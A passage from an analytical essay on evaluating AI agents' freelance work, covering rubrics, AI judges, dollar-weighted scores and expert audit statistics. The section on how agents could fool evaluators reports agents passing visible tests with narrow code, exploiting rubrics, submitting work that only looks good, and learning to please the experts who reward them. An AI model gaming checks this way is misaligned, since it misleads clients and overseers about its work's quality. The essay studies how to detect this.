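of cases. High agreement therefore doesn't establish that the judges could recognize the few acceptable projects. When they instead had to decide which of two AI submissions was better, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues themselves expect agreement to fall as the agents' work gets better and its flaws become harder to spot.

Yi and colleagues haven't measured agreement between experts. Under their pass rule, an agent's score could depend heavily on which expert writes the criteria. Suppose an agent meets each required criterion with an independent probability of 90%. It would complete 59% of jobs if the expert writes five required criteria, but only 12% if a more thorough expert writes 20.

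### How an agent could fool them

An agent could pass software tests with code that works only in the cases they cover. Vaid's agents did this when they could see the tests. Hiding the tests makes this harder, but the agent still has no reason to do well at anything the tests don't measure.

A rubric has the same weakness, and UpBench gives the agent the rubric along with the job. If a client asks for a report on competitors, the rubric might require five recommendations with a rationale for each. The agent then knows that a sixth recommendation is pointless and that five weak ones may be enough. Upwork also tells its experts to avoid subjective terms such as "professional" and to ignore any quality beyond the stated criteria. Experts can skip a criterion they lack the skills or tools to check. The instructions to experts say that an acceptable project must avoid the pitfalls, but even these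 may not matter much, because they don't count toward completion as Yi and colleagues define it.

Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so they ask for an overall judgment instead. An agent can still try to impress the judges with work that only looks good. For one project, which asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a new bathroom, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator. Its 3D model was crude and malformed, but a judge could see this only by opening the model.

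This is also why the Center for AI Safety doesn't rely on an AI judge, which would be much cheaper. The center built one and adjusted it until it passed about 3% of the work by four earlier agents, the same share that human judges had passed. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The AI judge still ranked the models in largely the right order, so it may be good enough for choosing between agents but not for measuring how good they are.

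The Center for AI Safety blames the AI judge's poor command of professional software. The agents' setup may also have contributed, because the newer agents revised their work until an AI critic approved it, which could have made the work especially convincing to another AI. Training an agent on such a judge would further encourage work that merely convinces an AI, because every fake that passed would earn a reward.

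### How prices can reverse a ranking

Counting dollars instead of jobs can change which agent looks better. Suppose two agents each attempt nine jobs worth $100 and one worth $2,000:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $100 jobs completed | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| $2,000 jobs completed | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Share of jobs completed | 90% | 10% |
| Dollars earned | $900 | $2,000 |
| Share of dollars earned | 31% | 69% |

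A dollar-weighted ranking would put agent B first, even though a client with a small job should hire agent A. Pass rate and earnings also ranked agents differently, on a smaller scale, on the Remote Labor Index. Grok 4 passed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% versus 1.7%) but earned less ($858 versus $1,180).

Dollar weights also make a score noisier, because a few expensive jobs can decide it. If the prices are p₁, p₂ and so on, the weighted score is about as precise as an unweighted one based on

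(sum of p)² / (sum of p²)

jobs. For the ten jobs in the table, that is 2,900² / 4,090,000, or about two. The median project on the Remote Labor Index cost $200, but prices went above $10,000. An agent that completed only one $10,000 project would earn almost six times as much as Manus did with its six.

A total in dollars helps estimate how much paid work agents could take over, but it is less useful for measuring quality because prices also reflect clients' wealth and urgency. The prices can also be unreliable. The Remote Labor Index uses what freelancers said they had charged, without adjusting for inflation. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* estimates its prices and reports a total of roughly $1.6 million for over 1,100 tasks averaging about $306, although 1,100 tasks at that average would total only about $337,000.

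Yi and colleagues also use prices to compare AI, human work and a combination of the two. They calculate the expected value of each option as

s · V − c

where s is the chance of success, V the value of a successful job and c the cost of the attempt. This treats a failure as worth nothing, when it could do harm. If an agent builds a $500 website successfully 90% of the time, the formula gives $450 before costs. If the other 10% have a security flaw that costs the client $2,000, the expected value is only $250.

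### Auditing a random sample of real jobs

A platform could check whether clients are overrating an agent's current work by comparing their ratings with the results of the random expert inspections suggested earlier. Benchmarks can't show this because they use old jobs.

The number of audits depends on the question. If experts inspect n jobs and find nothing wrong, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, at most

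1 − 0.05^(1/n)

It takes 59 audits with no errors to rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out one above 1%. Mazeika and colleagues checked their own judges by having two of the researchers review 50 projects. They found no case where the judges had wrongly rejected an agent's work, so at the same confidence level, at most 5.8% of rejections were wrong. That limit is still high compared with Manus's score of 2.5%. If 5.8% of the rejected projects had really been acceptable, Manus's true score would have been about 8%.

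Estimating how far ratings are off takes more audits. Suppose an agent has finished 10,000 jobs, and clients rated 95% of them as good. Experts inspect 400. They reject 60 jobs that clients had liked and accept four that clients had disliked. The corrected estimate is

95% + (4 − 60) / 400 = 81%

with a margin of error of about 3.7 percentage points. The experts' verdicts alone would give the same estimate with a margin of 3.8 points, so the 10,000 ratings added almost nothing. If the experts had rejected only 12 jobs that clients liked, the estimate would be 93%, and using the ratings would make 400 audits about as precise as 650 without them. Ratings thus reduce the need for audits mainly when they are already fairly accurate.

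At $28.50 per job, 400 audits would cost $11,400. If the average job costs $100, that is about 1% of what clients paid for the 10,000 jobs. It would be 4% with the $100 inspections from the earlier example of a hidden flaw. Either amount seems affordable for a large platform. Using audits to tell two good agents apart is much more expensive. Distinguishing 85% from 83% takes about 5,270 verdicts per agent, which would cost about $300,000 for the pair even at $28.50 each.

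Experts also make mistakes, and more audits don't correct them. Suppose 10% of jobs are flawed, and experts catch 80% of these but wrongly reject 5% of the good ones. They will then reject

0.8 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5%

of all jobs, however many they inspect. A platform could measure both error rates by mixing in jobs with known flaws and jobs that specialists have checked thoroughly. This wouldn't help with flaws that nobody knows to plant, or with damage that appears only after a year.

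An expert who reads only the job post may not know what the client needed either. Hong, Burnham and Bye avoided this problem in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) by testing AI on work that they and their colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. They judged the AI's work by the standards they expect of human work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A platform could ask the client to explain the job to the expert before the inspection, though the client might refuse or have to be paid for the time.

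The sample must also include contracts the agent canceled and jobs it declined. Otherwise the agent could avoid audits the same way freelancers avoid bad ratings.

If the developer uses the experts' verdicts as a reward, the agent may learn what those experts tend to check. A second group of experts, whose verdicts are never used in training, could detect this. If the first group's acceptance rate rises from 80% to 95% while the second group's stays at 80%, the agent has learned to please the first group without doing better work.
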